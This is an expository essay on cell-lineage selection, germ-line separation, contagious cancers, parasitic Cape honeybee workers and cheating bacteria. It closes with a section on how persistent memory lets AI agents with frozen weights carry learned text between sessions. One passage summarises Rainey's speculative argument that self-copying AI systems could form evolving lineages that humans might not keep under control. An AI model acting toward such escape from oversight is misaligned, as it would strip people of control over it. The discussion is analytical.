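The harmful mutation starts to decline in the second generation when offspring grow from one cell, but keeps spreading when they grow from large fragments. All the fragments of one generation carry the same mixture of mutated and unmutated cells, so selection has no differences among them to act on. An egg from an unmutated cell, by contrast, grows into a body without the mutation. The fragments leave fewer offspring than unmutated bodies elsewhere in the population, but only by about half a per cent in the first generation and 11% in the fifth. Eventually the mutated line replaces the other cells, and selection between bodies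 then acts on fully mutated ones.

Experiments with the slime mould *Dictyostelium* support this reasoning. Its amoebae gather into a group that builds a fruiting body, in which some cells form a sterile stalk and others become spores. Howe and colleagues describe experiments that forced selection to act within groups. Cell lines that contributed less to the stalk then spread, although in nature selection between groups works against them.

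There is much less evidence from animals. Laboratories have kept asexual strains of the flatworm *Schmidtea mediterranea* for decades. These worms reproduce only by splitting, and they appear to function as well as the sexual strains. They do have the variation needed for competition, since individuals from asexual populations carry more varied mitochondria than individuals from sexual ones. Howe and colleagues think that even rare returns to a single cell might prevent conflict, and that apparently asexual species may have sex unobserved. It is also not always clear how wide a bottleneck is. Howe and colleagues treat *Hydra* as an animal that can go for long periods without a one-cell stage, while Reusch and colleagues think that a single cell may found each of its buds.

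Early separation does not stop competition among the germ cells. In men, the stem cells that produce sperm divide for decades, and some mutations make them multiply faster but cause disorders in the children who inherit them. *Positive Selection for New Disease Mutations in the Human Germline* discusses the mutations behind multiple endocrine neoplasia type 2B, an inherited cancer syndrome, and Apert syndrome, in which bones of the skull fuse too early. Both syndromes are more common, and increase more steeply with the father's age, than a higher mutation rate per cell division would explain. A child who inherits such a mutation has it in every cell, so selection between people acts on it at full strength.

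### When cell-lineage selection helps the body

Many mutations that harm an organism also harm its cells, and then the two terms of Price's equation have the same sign. *Evolutionary Consequences of Mutation and Selection Within an Individual* (Otto and Orive, 1995) cites a 1936 study of 39 fruit-fly mutations that kill any fly with two copies. Of these mutations, 23 also killed individual skin cells with two copies.

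Otto and Orive modelled an organism that grows without a fixed plan, as a coral does, from one unmutated cell. Its cells divide *k* times before one of them founds an offspring. Each division may introduce a harmful mutation, and mutated cells then divide at a fraction *β* of the normal rate. Suppose *k* is 50 and a line of cells gains an average of one harmful mutation per generation. If mutated cells divide as fast as the others (*β* = 1), 63% of offspring start with at least one new harmful mutation. If they divide at 90% of the normal rate, the model gives about 28%. The small difference in rate has a large effect because it compounds over fifty divisions. When mutated cells divide slowly or die, this removes mutations that would otherwise be removed through the loss of whole organisms.

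Real handicaps can be larger than this. Otto and Orive estimated from experiments on fruit flies that cells with two copies of one lethal mutation divided at about 79% of the normal rate. They also cite a variegated maple whose white-tipped branches grow a third as fast as its green ones. When a bud reverts to green, its descendants make up 95% of the tree's foliage within ten years on average. In barley grown from X-rayed seeds, shoots that formed early showed 30 to 50% more mutations than late shoots, whose founding cells had been through more rounds of competition.

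The same process can spread useful mutations. If the mutation in the invented example instead increased the number of offspring a body had, late separation would pass it to 57% of those offspring rather than 1.3%. Reusch and colleagues describe cell-lineage selection as a first filter, which removes some harmful mutations and enriches useful ones before selection acts on whole modules. But in organisms with two copies of each chromosome, the filter works only on mutations that have an effect even when the second copy is intact.

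The geneticist Ian Hastings studied one way around this obstacle. When a cell divides, its two copies of a chromosome sometimes exchange stretches of DNA, which can leave a daughter cell with the mutation on both copies. *The Molecular Anatomy of Spontaneous Germline Mutations in Human Testes* reports his calculation that selection against such cells in the germ line could reduce a population's burden of harmful mutations by up to a hundredfold. Hastings also recognised the opposite case, in which a mutation is favoured among germ cells but harms the offspring, as seems to happen in the two human syndromes.

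Whether starting from one cell is an advantage therefore depends on the mutation. Mutations that make cells divide faster but harm the body spread most easily when offspring start from many cells. Otto and Orive found the reverse for mutations that slow cell division. When mutated cells divided at less than about 98% of the normal rate, populations whose offspring started from many randomly chosen cells carried fewer harmful mutations than those whose offspring started from one. A mixed founding group still contains some healthy cells, which outgrow the others. Without this competition between cells, starting from many cells only increases the load of harmful mutations.

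### Chance in small pools of stem cells

These calculations treat the number of cells as large, but the growing tip of many plants contains only three or four true stem cells. In such a small pool, chance can outweigh differences in growth. In a standard model of a pool of fixed size, each division of one stem cell pushes another cell out at random. The chance that a single mutated cell's descendants eventually take over a pool of *n* cells is then

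(1 − 1/*r*) / (1 − 1/*r*ⁿ)

where *r* is the mutated cell's rate of division relative to the others. A mutation with no effect takes over with probability 1/*n*. In a pool of four, that is 25%. A mutation that speeds up division by 5% raises the chance only to 27%, and one that slows it by 5% lowers it only to 23%. In a pool of a thousand, the same 5% advantage raises the chance from 0.1% to 4.8%.

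Klekowski and Kazarinova-Fukshansky had modelled this situation in 1984, with a few cells at the tip founding the next stretch of growth at regular intervals. They found that selection within the plant could still strongly affect how common mutations became. Otto and Orive adapted their model to let new mutations arise continually. Selection still removed harmful mutations, but less effectively than in an organism without fixed growing tips, and least effectively when the founding groups were small and formed often.

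Evidence from real trees is mixed. *Genetic diversity within a tree and alternative indexes for different evolutionary effects* (2024) cites an analysis of sequencing data in which somatic mutations appeared neutral while branches grew and harmful only in the next generation. If so, there would be almost no selection among cell lineages within a tree. Beaulieu, Avila de Dios and Seymour (2026), in *Somatic selection shapes mutation accumulation in Citrus sinensis*, looked for selection in the old orange tree mentioned earlier. They point out that earlier studies may have found too few mutations to detect it.

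Beaulieu and colleagues compared mutations that cut a protein short, which are usually damaging, with mutations that leave the protein unchanged. The protein-shortening mutations were rarer than expected by chance among mutations shared by neighbouring leaves, which must have passed through the stem cells of a growing tip. They were also rarer than expected among mutations that differed between trees of the wider clone, but not among mutations confined to one leaf. This suggests that selection among stem cells removes damaging mutations.

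The team also found signs of selection in favour of some mutations. The old tree had an excess of mutations that change one amino acid in a protein, and genes for maintaining stem cells and repairing DNA were over-represented among those affected. Human tumours show similar patterns. The excess appeared both in mutations shared between leaves and in those confined to one leaf, but repeat sequencing confirmed only 47 to 67% of the single-leaf mutations. There was no such excess between the clonal trees. A mutation that spreads within a leaf will not reach a new tree unless it also enters a bud that a grower propagates.

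### Conflict between cells

In the 1980s the biologist Leo Buss argued that early separation of the germ line evolved out of competition between cells. If a mutation makes some cells become germ cells earlier than usual, offspring that grow from those cells inherit the early timing. A faster-growing mutant cell that later arises in their bodies cannot enter the eggs or sperm, so a body cell can spread its genes only by helping the related germ cells to reproduce. On this view, separation resulted from conflict between cells and made complex bodies possible by suppressing it.

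Development from a single cell poses a serious difficulty for this theory. Radzvilavicius, Hadjivasiliou and colleagues (2016), in *Selection for Mitochondrial Quality Drives Evolution of the Germline*, point out that an offspring that inherits a selfish mutation carries it in all its cells, so there are no cooperative cells left to exploit. Early separation therefore protects only against selfish mutants that arise anew in each generation. In the invented example, if one body in a thousand acquires such a mutant line at 1% of its stem cells, separation after 5 cycles instead of 100 prevents a loss of only about 0.01% in the number of offspring the next generation produces. The benefit is larger if such mutants are common, but the earliest animals probably had few cells in which they could arise.

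Plants and corals are a second difficulty. Buss argued that rigid walls hold plant cells in place, so a selfish line cannot spread through the body as a tumour can. The orange tree suggests that some mutated lines may still expand locally. Corals, sponges and flatworms have no such walls, yet they keep making germ cells from adult stem cells. According to Howe and colleagues, only a few animal groups separate the germ line strictly and early, among them vertebrates, molluscs, and the group that includes insects and roundworms, so the common ancestor of animals probably did not separate it this way.

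Conflict theory also predicts that animals that don't separate their germ cells early suffer more from selfish cell lines. Apart from cancer, clear cases are rare, and most come from organisms whose bodies fuse with others. Howe and colleagues caution that few researchers have looked for such cases in animals such as *Hydra*. They suggest that separate germ cells first evolved because dividing labour made the organism more productive, and that conflict may later have moved the separation earlier. This weaker version of Buss's argument fits the evidence better because it allows for many animal lineages to have evolved separate germ cells without moving the separation earlier.

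### Fewer copying errors

A simpler explanation dates back to Weismann. Every cell division risks copying errors, and the cells in an adult's working tissues divide many times and suffer damage from their own metabolism. A line of cells that separates early and then rests can keep a copy of the genome with fewer errors.

Separating the germ line early keeps cell divisions few in the eggs of mammals, but it works poorly for sperm. Burian gives about 31 cell divisions on the way to a human egg, all complete before the woman is born, and 25 in a female mouse. For men, Radzvilavicius and colleagues give about 30 divisions by puberty and 400 by age 30, and add that the testes have a high metabolic rate. In these respects the cells that make sperm resemble bone marrow, which also produces cells in bulk throughout life.

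Plants show that a lineage can also keep cell divisions few without separating its germ line early. The 100 or so divisions mentioned earlier for a 50-year-old tree are well below the figure for a 30-year-old man. A defender of the explanation could reply that plants get the same benefit in another way, which confirms that the benefit matters. But then the explanation predicts only that lineages will limit copying errors somehow, not which of them will seal off a germ line. The necessary counts are missing for corals. In 2021 Reusch and colleagues knew of no study that had measured how many divisions cells go through over repeated cycles of clonal reproduction.

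### Mitochondrial quality

Radzvilavicius and colleagues propose a third explanation involving mitochondria, the small structures that supply most of an animal cell's energy. Mitochondria have their own DNA, which offspring usually inherit from the mother alone. When a cell divides, its mitochondria double in number and each daughter cell receives a random half, so one may get more of the mutated mitochondria than the other.

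Each division thus has two effects. It adds copying errors, which lower the average quality of the eggs, and it makes the eggs differ more from one another. Selection can act on those differences, since offspring from the worst eggs do badly and offspring from the best do well. If a cell has *M* mitochondria and a fraction *p*₀ of them are mutated at the start, the variance of the mutated fraction after *n* divisions, leaving out new mutations, is

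*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)[1 − (1 − 1/(2*M* − 1))ⁿ]

If a cell has 50 mitochondria and 24% of them are mutated, the standard deviation of the mutated share among its descendants is about 7 percentage points after three divisions and 13 after ten. Forming eggs late, after more divisions, therefore produces more very good eggs and more very bad ones. Separating the germ line early reduces the number of errors but also reduces this variation.

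The model gives a cell a fitness of 1 − *s*(*m*/*M*)², where *m* is the number of mutated mitochondria, *M* is the total number, and *s* is the strength of selection, usually set at 1. A cell with half its mitochondria mutated then loses only a quarter of its fitness. This reflects how people with mitochondrial diseases often show no symptoms until most of their mitochondria are mutated. In simulated populations of 500 organisms, Radzvilavicius and colleagues introduced a gene that set germ cells apart after three divisions instead of ten. They started it at a frequency of 5% and counted how often it took over. A gene with no effect would take over in 5% of runs. The gene for early separation took over more often than that when copying errors were frequent, and less often when most mutations came from background damage, such as that from ultraviolet light, which accumulates whether or not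 cells divide.

In the model, more complex bodies increased the advantage of forming eggs late rather than separating the germ line early. An organism with more tissues was more likely to have one that, by chance, had a high share of bad mitochondria. Because its fitness depended on its worst tissue, selection for good eggs was stronger.

This explanation fits plants and corals best. Mitochondrial DNA changes at least ten times more slowly than nuclear DNA in plants, corals and sponges, and ten to fifty times faster in mammals. Comb jellies, which apparently evolved a germ line independently, also have fast-changing mitochondrial DNA. Tube anemones, relatives of corals, offer a partial test within the group. Their mitochondrial DNA changes fast, and their larvae have gonads, which may mean they set germ cells apart early. Radzvilavicius and colleagues also predict fewer copying errors in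 the mitochondria of moss animals, which lost their early germ line, than in relatives that kept it.

The evidence is mostly a correlation across very distantly related groups, and causation could run the other way, since a lineage that copies its mitochondria only a few times per generation can tolerate more errors per copy. The simulations also used mutation rates far above natural ones. In a version with 60 divisions, early separation of the germ line was advantageous at rates about a hundred times lower, but Radzvilavicius and colleagues ask readers to trust the direction of the effects, not the absolute numbers.

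Researchers also disagree about how much mitochondrial mutations matter. Otto and Orive calculated that these mutations rarely take over a cell, because chance and selection among the mitochondria inside it remove most of them, and concluded that the burden they place on a population could be ignored. Radzvilavicius and colleagues left this selection out of their model, reasoning that it acts much like a lower mutation rate. But if it lowers the effective rate enough, late egg formation is favoured in their own model, which removes the case for an early germ line.

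Later modelling casts doubt on one extension of the theory. Large eggs contain so many mitochondria that an embryo's first divisions hardly sort them, so egg cells set aside early are too much alike. Radzvilavicius and colleagues suggested that extra divisions among the egg's precursors restore the variety and produce a surplus of cells. This would explain why a human female forms more than six million precursors before birth but has only about half a million left at puberty. *The need for high-quality oocyte mitochondria at extreme ploidy* (2021) presents a more detailed model, in which random loss on this scale barely changes the average or the variance of mutations among the surviving cells. Realistic selection against the worst cells did not explain the later wave of egg-cell deaths either.

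### What plants and corals have instead of an early germ line

Several features of plants provide some of the protection of a sealed germ line. Cell walls prevent mutated cells from migrating, and the central stem cells described earlier divide slowly, which limits copying errors.

The layered growing tips of many flowering plants are another partial substitute for a sealed-off germ line. Cells in the outer layers mostly divide sideways, so their descendants stay in the same layer. The outermost layer forms the plant's skin, the second forms the tissue beneath it and the eggs and pollen, and the inner cells form internal tissue. A mutation in the outermost layer or the inner cells therefore does not normally reach the seeds. But Burian notes that a mutated line can persist in its layer indefinitely, whereas conifers and grasses have less strict layers and may lose such lines more easily.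 A plant grown from a cutting also inherits the mutations of every layer, so the layers protect only offspring grown from seed.

Plant stem cells also lose their positions by chance. In *Arabidopsis*, the same three or four cells can occupy the centre of the tip for seven to nine days, but eventually growth pushes both daughters of one of them outwards, and a neighbour's descendant takes its place. A mutation in the displaced cell then disappears from the centre, but it can persist in a side branch that has already inherited it. Only buds within the mutated sector, which spans a third or a quarter of the stem's circumference, can inherit the mutation.

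Reproducing by seed adds a one-cell bottleneck after this growth. Pollen and egg cells also carry only one copy of each chromosome, which exposes harmful mutations that a second copy had masked. Reusch and colleagues suggest this removes many of the mutations that build up during long periods of clonal growth.

Corals lack cell walls and layered tips, but they too return to a single cell when they spawn. Between spawnings, buds and broken branches start from many cells. Conn and colleagues found no mutation in elkhorn coral that was fixed throughout a polyp, so mixtures of mutated and unmutated cells evidently persist for years, long enough for competition to act on them. Howe and colleagues point to further controls that animals generally have, such as confining stem cells to particular sites and killing abnormal cells. It is still unknown whether these controls are the reason selfish cell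 lines are rare in corals.

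## Body cells and worker bees that found lineages of their own

A selfish cell line that never gets into its body's eggs, sperm or fragments normally dies with that body, however well it competed there. A few such lines have survived by moving into other bodies. In South Africa, the descendants of a single worker bee have similarly spread through colonies of another subspecies. In laboratory bacteria, by contrast, cells that exploited their group became the group's means of reproducing.

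### Why most cancers die with their host

A tumour evolves through cell-lineage selection, but Howe and colleagues give three reasons why this evolution is short-sighted. It lasts at most one lifetime, too short for selection to build anything complex. Conditions in a tumour also vary so much from place to place and over time that selection has no consistent direction. Finally, a successful mutant can take over one animal's tumour but cannot spread to other animals. For this reason they distinguish cancer cells from true cheats, such as egg-laying workers, whose descendants may outlive the colony.

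Each new cancer therefore starts again from healthy cells. In a database of 463 human melanomas, 94% of the mutations each occurred in only one patient, according to Herald Corp's *Cancer that spreads like an infection?*. Even if tumour cells reached another person, they would probably die there. *Some animals catch cancer from others in their species* (Mason, 2026) attributes this to the strength of the human immune system, the genetic differences between people, and the fragility of the tumour cells.

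### Cancers that move from animal to animal

Biologists recognise a contagious cancer by its DNA. An ordinary tumour's DNA closely matches that of the animal it grows in, while a contagious tumour's DNA matches that of tumours in other animals, because they all descend from one founder's cells. In July 2026, a team from the University of Vermont described the newest example in *Nature*, a melanoma in brown bullhead catfish from a lake on the border between Vermont and Quebec. Herald Corp reports that 59% of the mutations found only in the cancer cells were shared by at least 14 of 16 fish. Nobody knows how the cancer spreads, but it has been found only in fish old enough to breed, which press together when they spawn.

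Giersch, Sevigny and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in natural infection outcomes and cancer cell release from soft-shell clams*, count one earlier lineage in dogs, two in Tasmanian devils and at least ten in bivalves such as clams and mussels. The best-studied ones differ greatly in age and in the harm they do:

| Lineage | Estimated origin | Route between animals | Usual effect on the host |
|---|---|---|---|
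| Dog venereal tumour | 4,000 to 8,500 years ago | Mating | Seldom fatal |
| First devil facial tumour | About 1986 | Biting | Fatal |
| Second devil facial tumour | About 2011 | Biting | Fatal |
| Soft-shell clam cancer | More than 200 years ago | Probably seawater | Fatal in some clams, mild in others |

The dog tumour is the oldest known cancer. Baez-Ortega, Gori and colleagues sequenced the protein-coding DNA of 546 tumours from 43 countries and used the mutations to build a dated family tree (*Somatic evolution and global expansion of an ancient transmissible cancer lineage*, 2019). The cancer began in a single dog, probably in Asia. It seems to have stayed in that region for thousands of years, reached the Americas about 500 years ago, and then spread from there to Africa and back to Europe and Asia, probably with dogs on ships.

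This long history has not made the tumour steadily better at spreading. Baez-Ortega and colleagues found little sign that selection still favours new mutations in it, and selection removes harmful ones mainly from essential genes. A lineage without sex has no way to shed slightly harmful mutations, so they can pile up, a process called Muller's ratchet. The tumour may therefore be slowly declining despite its worldwide spread. According to *A Sixth Modality of Infectious Disease*, it has repeatedly picked up fresh mitochondria from the dogs it lives in, which is a partial remedy.

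The devil tumours spread through bites and survive in a new host by avoiding its immune system. Most cells display proteins called MHC class I, which help the immune system recognise foreign tissue. Stammnitz, Gori and colleagues (2023), in *The evolution of two transmissible cancers in Tasmanian devils*, explain that the first tumour switches off the genes for these proteins. The second usually displays them, but its versions of the proteins may be so similar to the host's that the immune system does not react. The first tumour went unnoticed for about ten years. Early in that period, one animal passed it to at least six others, and these infections gave rise to the tumour's six main branches.

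Stammnitz and colleagues also traced one infected mother whose facial tumour contained two cell lines. The line that made up about 90% of the tumour infected her offspring, while the other 10% matched the secondary tumours inside her own body. This is a single case, but it shows that selection within a host and selection between hosts can favour different cells. Another tumour contained a mixture of two long-separated lines, which suggests that a bite can transfer more than one cell. If so, the move to a new host is not always a one-cell bottleneck, and competing lines can travel together.

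Clams rarely touch one another, so their cancer cells probably travel through the water. Giersch and colleagues kept 21 lightly infected clams in separate tanks and tested them every two weeks. The cancer killed nine, stayed at a low level in eleven and regressed in one. These proportions do not give the death rate among wild clams, because the team started with mild cases and left out animals that died within the first eight weeks. They detected cancer DNA in the tank water only when cancer cells made up more than about 24% of the cells in a clam's blood-like fluid. A clam therefore seems to release many cancer cells only when it is seriously ill.

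Bivalve cancers can also cross between species. *A single clonal lineage of transmissible cancer* describes a cancer that probably arose in one mussel species and now infects two others, one in South America and one in Europe. Contagious cancers may be more common than the known cases suggest. Julie Dragon, who worked on the catfish study, told Zimmer (2026) that scientists may not have been looking for them.

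### Worker policing and the Cape honeybee

Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they have ovaries. Male bees develop from unfertilised eggs, so a worker can in principle produce sons. Two controls normally prevent this. The queen releases chemical signals called pheromones that keep the workers' ovaries inactive, and workers eat most of the eggs that other workers lay, a behaviour called worker policing.

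Kin selection, which explains why workers help at all, also explains why they police one another. A worker is related by 1/2 to her own son and by 1/4 to her brother, the queen's son. Her relatedness to another worker's son depends on how many males the queen mated with. If *k* males fathered equal shares of the workers, it averages

1/8 + 1/(4*k*)

With one father, a worker's average relatedness to her sisters' sons is 3/8, which is higher than her relatedness to a brother, so she does better if those sons survive. With ten fathers it falls to 0.15, and she does better by removing her sisters' eggs and raising brothers. She is equally related to both when *k* = 2. Honeybee queens usually mate with many more than two males, so each worker gains by stopping the others from having sons, although she would gain still more from having sons of her own.

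The Cape honeybee, a subspecies from the far south of South Africa, doesn't fit this pattern. *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees* reports that more than 99% of the eggs laid by its reproducing workers develop into females, compared with less than 1% in other honeybees. Two of the nuclei that form as the egg matures fuse, which gives the egg two sets of chromosomes without sperm. The daughters are nearly copies of their mother. On average, a worker's daughter is therefore about as closely related to the other workers as a new daughter of the queen would be, so policing in a Cape colony brings little benefit through relatedness.

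Around 1990, beekeepers moved Cape bees north into the range of another subspecies, *Apis mellifera scutellata*. Cape workers entered the local colonies, activated their ovaries, produced queen-like pheromones and laid female eggs. The host colony loses its queen, the invaders gradually take over, and the colony eventually dies. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* reports losses of thousands of colonies a year across an area of about 275,000 square kilometres. All the parasitic workers in that area descend from one worker. She was not sterile by the test used here, because her daughters inherited her genes and any new mutation in her eggs could reach later colonies.

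Policing by *scutellata* workers did not stop the invaders. In 2002 Stephen Martin and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the parasites' ovaries became active even when the host queen was present, and that host workers failed to remove many of their eggs. Policing evolved against the host's own workers, whose eggs smell different from a queen's, so it offers less protection against outsiders whose eggs pass as the queen's. The invading lines varied greatly in their ability to dominate reproduction, and selection favoured the line that was best at it. Host colonies do show some resistance. *Reproductive parasitism by worker honey bees suppressed by queens* reports that queens can partly hold back parasitic workers by altering the secretions that make these workers resemble a queen.

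### Stem cells that take over another colony's gonads

In the sea squirt *Botryllus schlosseri*, a selfish cell line can spread without destroying the body it enters. This animal grows as a colony of small, genetically identical individuals that share a network of blood vessels. When two colonies touch, they join their blood vessels if they share at least one version of a highly variable recognition gene, and otherwise reject each other. After fusion, stem cells can pass from one colony into the other.

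In 1996 Douglas Stoner and Irving Weissman reported that the gonads of some fused colonies contained cells from the partner, in some cases only the partner's cells. Such a host kept feeding and growing but produced its partner's eggs or sperm. With Baruch Rinkevich, they later found that cells of the same genotypes tended to displace their partner's repeatedly, and that this ability was inherited. In 2005 Diana Laird and colleagues transplanted stem cells, in some cases a single cell, which colonised the recipient.

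The recognition gene limits the damage in two ways. It varies so much that unrelated colonies seldom match, so most stem cells never get the chance to invade another colony. Colonies that do fuse are usually relatives, so if one loses its gonads, the other's eggs and sperm still carry many of the same genes. Unlike a devil's tumour, the winning cells also need the joint colony to stay healthy, because they reproduce through its eggs and sperm.

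### Cheating cells that became a group's propagules

The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* provides the clearest case of a selfish line that ended up serving its group. In an undisturbed tube of broth, the bacteria soon use up the oxygen except near the surface. Some mutants overproduce a glue that holds their cells together in a mat floating at the surface. Making the glue slows a cell's growth. Further mutations produce cells, which biologists call cheats, that no longer make the glue but still benefit from the mat. Cheats grow faster than the cells that make the glue, and as they increase, the mat weakens and sinks.

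Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr proposed in 2010 that cheats could also give a mat a way to reproduce. A mat otherwise has none, since its cells are stuck together, but cheats can swim away. If a cheat's descendants later mutate back to making glue, they can found a new mat elsewhere. Cheats would then act as a primitive germ line, and the mat-builders as the soma.

Katrin Hammerschmidt, Caroline Rose, Kerr and Rainey tested the idea in an experiment published in 2014. They grew many mats in separate tubes and made them reproduce in one of two ways. In the first treatment, a mat had to stay intact and produce cheats, which the team used to start the next tube. Those cheats then had to produce new mat-builders. In the second treatment, the team removed the cheats and started each new mat from mat-builders. In both, the team replaced a line that failed with a copy of one that had succeeded, so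 selection acted on whole mats.

Where cheats served as propagules, the mats became better at producing offspring mats, and this success no longer depended simply on how fast their cells grew. One line evolved a genetic switch that moved its cells back and forth between the two forms. No such change occurred in the treatment that removed cheats, which kept each mat cooperative but left the mats without a life cycle that selection could improve.

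This depended heavily on the experimenters, who provided the fresh tubes, discarded failed lines and decided that a mat's cheats would found its successors. In nature, something in the environment would have to do these things. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, accordingly says that exploiting cells can become germline-like propagules "under appropriate ecological conditions". He sees contagious cancers and these bacteria as two possible outcomes of the same event, in which a lineage produces a new evolving lineage from within itself. The new lineage may escape and live at the expense of the old one, or it may become part of how the old one reproduces. He calls the second kind of change autogenic when it creates a new individual on which selection can act.

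Rainey extends the argument to AI, which humans produced and still regard as a tool, in an analysis he describes as speculative. In his view, today's language models persist and improve through retraining but do not reproduce, so they can influence human evolution but do not form lineages of their own. That could change if AI systems copied themselves with heritable differences, or if each child received a system derived from its parents'. He also imagines companies that store their routines and accumulated knowledge in AI systems, which can be copied into new companies. Selection could then act on people and AI together, and people might not stay in control. He points to mitochondria, which descend from free-living bacteria and now work under the control of the cell's nucleus.

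### What decides between escape and integration

A standard equation from the study of infectious disease shows what a lineage needs once it leaves its original body. Let *R* be the average number of new hosts that each infected host infects:

*R* = *βN* / (*μ* + *α* + *γ*)

*N* is the number of hosts that could catch the infection, and *β* is the rate at which an infected host passes it to each of them. *μ* is the rate at which hosts die of other causes, *α* is the extra death rate from the infection, and *γ* is the rate at which hosts recover. The lineage can spread only if *R* is greater than 1.

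An ordinary tumour has no route out of the body, so *β* is zero and the tumour cannot spread to another host, however well it grows. Mating, biting and seawater provide a route, but the cells must also survive the new host's immune system, which is why so few tumours spread in these ways even though many animals mate, bite or live in the sea. The supply of hosts matters just as much. Ships brought the dog tumour to new populations of dogs, and beekeepers brought the Cape workers to colonies whose defences the workers could get past.

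A lineage with both a route and a supply of hosts can persist even if it harms them. Suppose an infected animal would otherwise live for four more years (*μ* = 0.25), never recovers, and infects one other animal a year. If the tumour does no harm, *R* is 4. If it cuts the animal's remaining life to one year, *R* falls to 1. But if the faster growth that kills the animal also lets it infect three others a year, *R* is 3, and the tumour spreads despite killing its hosts. Harm and spread may be linked in this way in the clams, which released detectable cancer DNA only at high levels of disease. A milder tumour can also succeed, as the one in dogs does. It often stops growing or shrinks, according to *Immunology of naturally transmissible tumours*, and rarely kills healthy adult dogs.

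Destroying the group does more harm to a cheating lineage if that lineage can reach the next generation only through the group's own reproduction. A *Pseudomonas* cheat that destroyed its mat too early reached no new tube, so selection favoured cheats whose descendants could rebuild a mat. A Cape worker's descendants can outlive the colony they ruin by moving to another, so the death of one colony does little to restrain them while others remain within reach. The winning stem cells in a fused *Botryllus* colony are an intermediate case, because they gain at the other colony's expense, but only as long as the shared body survives to breed.

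## Persistent memory as a form of inheritance

What an AI agent learns during a task is normally lost when the session ends, as a tumour normally dies with its host. But if the agent saves what it has learned to a file that later sessions read, the next instance starts with that file as well as the weights, which stay frozen.

### How an agent with frozen weights carries something forward

Persistent memory works in four steps. During or after a task, the agent writes something down, such as a fact about the user, a summary of what happened or a rule for next time. The software around the model saves this text. When a later session starts or a similar task comes up, the software or the agent finds the relevant text and puts it into the context. The model then works from the task and the retrieved text together. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving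 Agents*, write this as

*y* = π([*x*; *M*(*x*)])

where *x* is the new task, *M*(*x*) is the part of the memory *M* that the software retrieves for it, π is the model with its weights fixed, and *y* is the output. Memory affects the output only by changing the input.

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a typical example. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, each session begins with a fresh context, and two kinds of file carry knowledge between sessions. Users write the first kind, which holds instructions for a project, one person's work or a whole organisation. The agent writes the second kind, which holds notes based on the user's corrections and preferences. Every session loads the instructions and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's notes. Anthropic says the model treats both as context rather than enforced rules,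 so a note can influence a later session without binding it.

*How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025) explains that when a conversation outgrows the context, the software replaces it with a summary and then reloads the main memory files from disk. Details the agent saved in those files therefore survive word for word, while details that appeared only in the conversation may be missing from the summary.

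Other designs look up memories when they need them. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model checks a directory of files before it starts a task and can create, edit or delete files there. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about medical records. It stores each question with its code, then retrieves the four stored pairs whose questions are most similar to the new one.

Designs also differ in what they store. Some keep a full record of the agent's actions and their results, which researchers call a trajectory or an episode. In others, a model condenses these records into summaries, general rules or reusable procedures known as skills. Either kind of text can outlast the model that wrote it. Tzolov (2026), in *Spring AI Agentic Patterns (Part 6)*, describes a file-based memory, inspired by Claude Code's, that works with language models from any provider.

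### Four things that can happen to a memory

Whether an agent with memory is still sterile depends on whether later agents can read that memory. If the software deletes it when the task ends, later agents start from the checkpoint alone, and the agent is as sterile as a worker bee. But an agent can still influence later ones if the deletion is incomplete. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) presents a system that writes guidance for each task and discards it afterwards, but keeps a record of what the agent did. Agents on later tasks never see the guidance, but they can still learn from the actions it led to.

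In the second case, one continuing agent keeps its memory, such as a personal assistant that has worked for the same user for a year. Each session changes the memory that the next one starts from, so later sessions inherit from earlier ones, just as new liver cells inherit from older ones. The agent as a whole is like a long-lived body. It accumulates changes, which disappear when someone deletes the memory, and it is sterile if no other agent ever reads that memory.

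In the third case, someone copies the memory into a new agent. A company might find that one assistant has become good at its job and start ten more with the same notes. The new assistants inherit what the first one learned, much as a cutting inherits the mutations of its branch, and their memories can then diverge. Anthropic leaves the storage of the memory tool's files to the application's developer, who can copy the directory like any other folder. Whether an agent resembles a single long-lived body or a plant that reproduces by cuttings therefore depends only on the developer's choice, whereas a mouse cannot use its liver cells as a germ line.

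In the fourth case, many agents read and write one store, so one agent's change can reach agents already at work as well as those that start later. *Give Your Agent Memory*, a third-party guide for agent builders on managed-agent-command.pages.dev, describes such a central store, which sessions can search, edit and add to. An organisation's instruction files also reach many agents, but people write them, so an agent's discovery gets in only if a person adds it.

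| What happens to the memory | What other agents start from | Closest comparison | Is the agent sterile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software deletes it after the task | The checkpoint | A sterile worker | Yes |
| One agent keeps it | The checkpoint | A long-lived body | Yes, though its sessions are not |
| Someone copies it into new agents | The checkpoint and a copy of the memory | A cutting or a coral fragment | No |
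| Many agents share it | The checkpoint and the shared store | Loosely, fused sea squirts that exchange stem cells | No |

Most experiments on agent memory study the second case, in which one agent adds to its own store. They are also relevant to the last two cases. Because the weights are frozen, a session inherits only text from the previous one, and a new agent built on the same model would inherit the same text from a copy of the store.

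### Exact copies and unreliable summaries

Copying a memory file reproduces every character, so an agent can inherit it without errors. Errors arise when a model rewrites the text, which many systems do repeatedly to keep the memory short.

A survey of agent memory, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), calls the result "summarization drift". In its example, a 350-turn conversation is summarised at least three times in a week. After enough summaries, the agent has only a generic version of events that fails in unusual cases. Rewriting can also exaggerate memories. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how a user's mild preference could grow stronger with each summary until the agent does something the user didn't want.

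*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) measures this kind of drift. As models repeatedly extracted and merged stored memories, they increasingly altered the recorded time of an event or its status as planned, uncertain or complete. Other conditions also varied between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole trend. In a more controlled test that held the rest of the context fixed, replacing one correct memory with a distorted one raised three models' failure rates by 84 to 93 percentage points. This was nearly as harmful as removing the memory.

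Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, isolated the effect of repeated rewriting. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without memory. The puzzles came from ARC-AGI, in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. They then had the model condense the correct solutions into general lessons. When it did this for all the puzzles in one pass, it still solved all 19. When it updated its lessons after each puzzle, its success rate fell to about 53% by the tenth round, although it had seen only correct solutions to these same puzzles.

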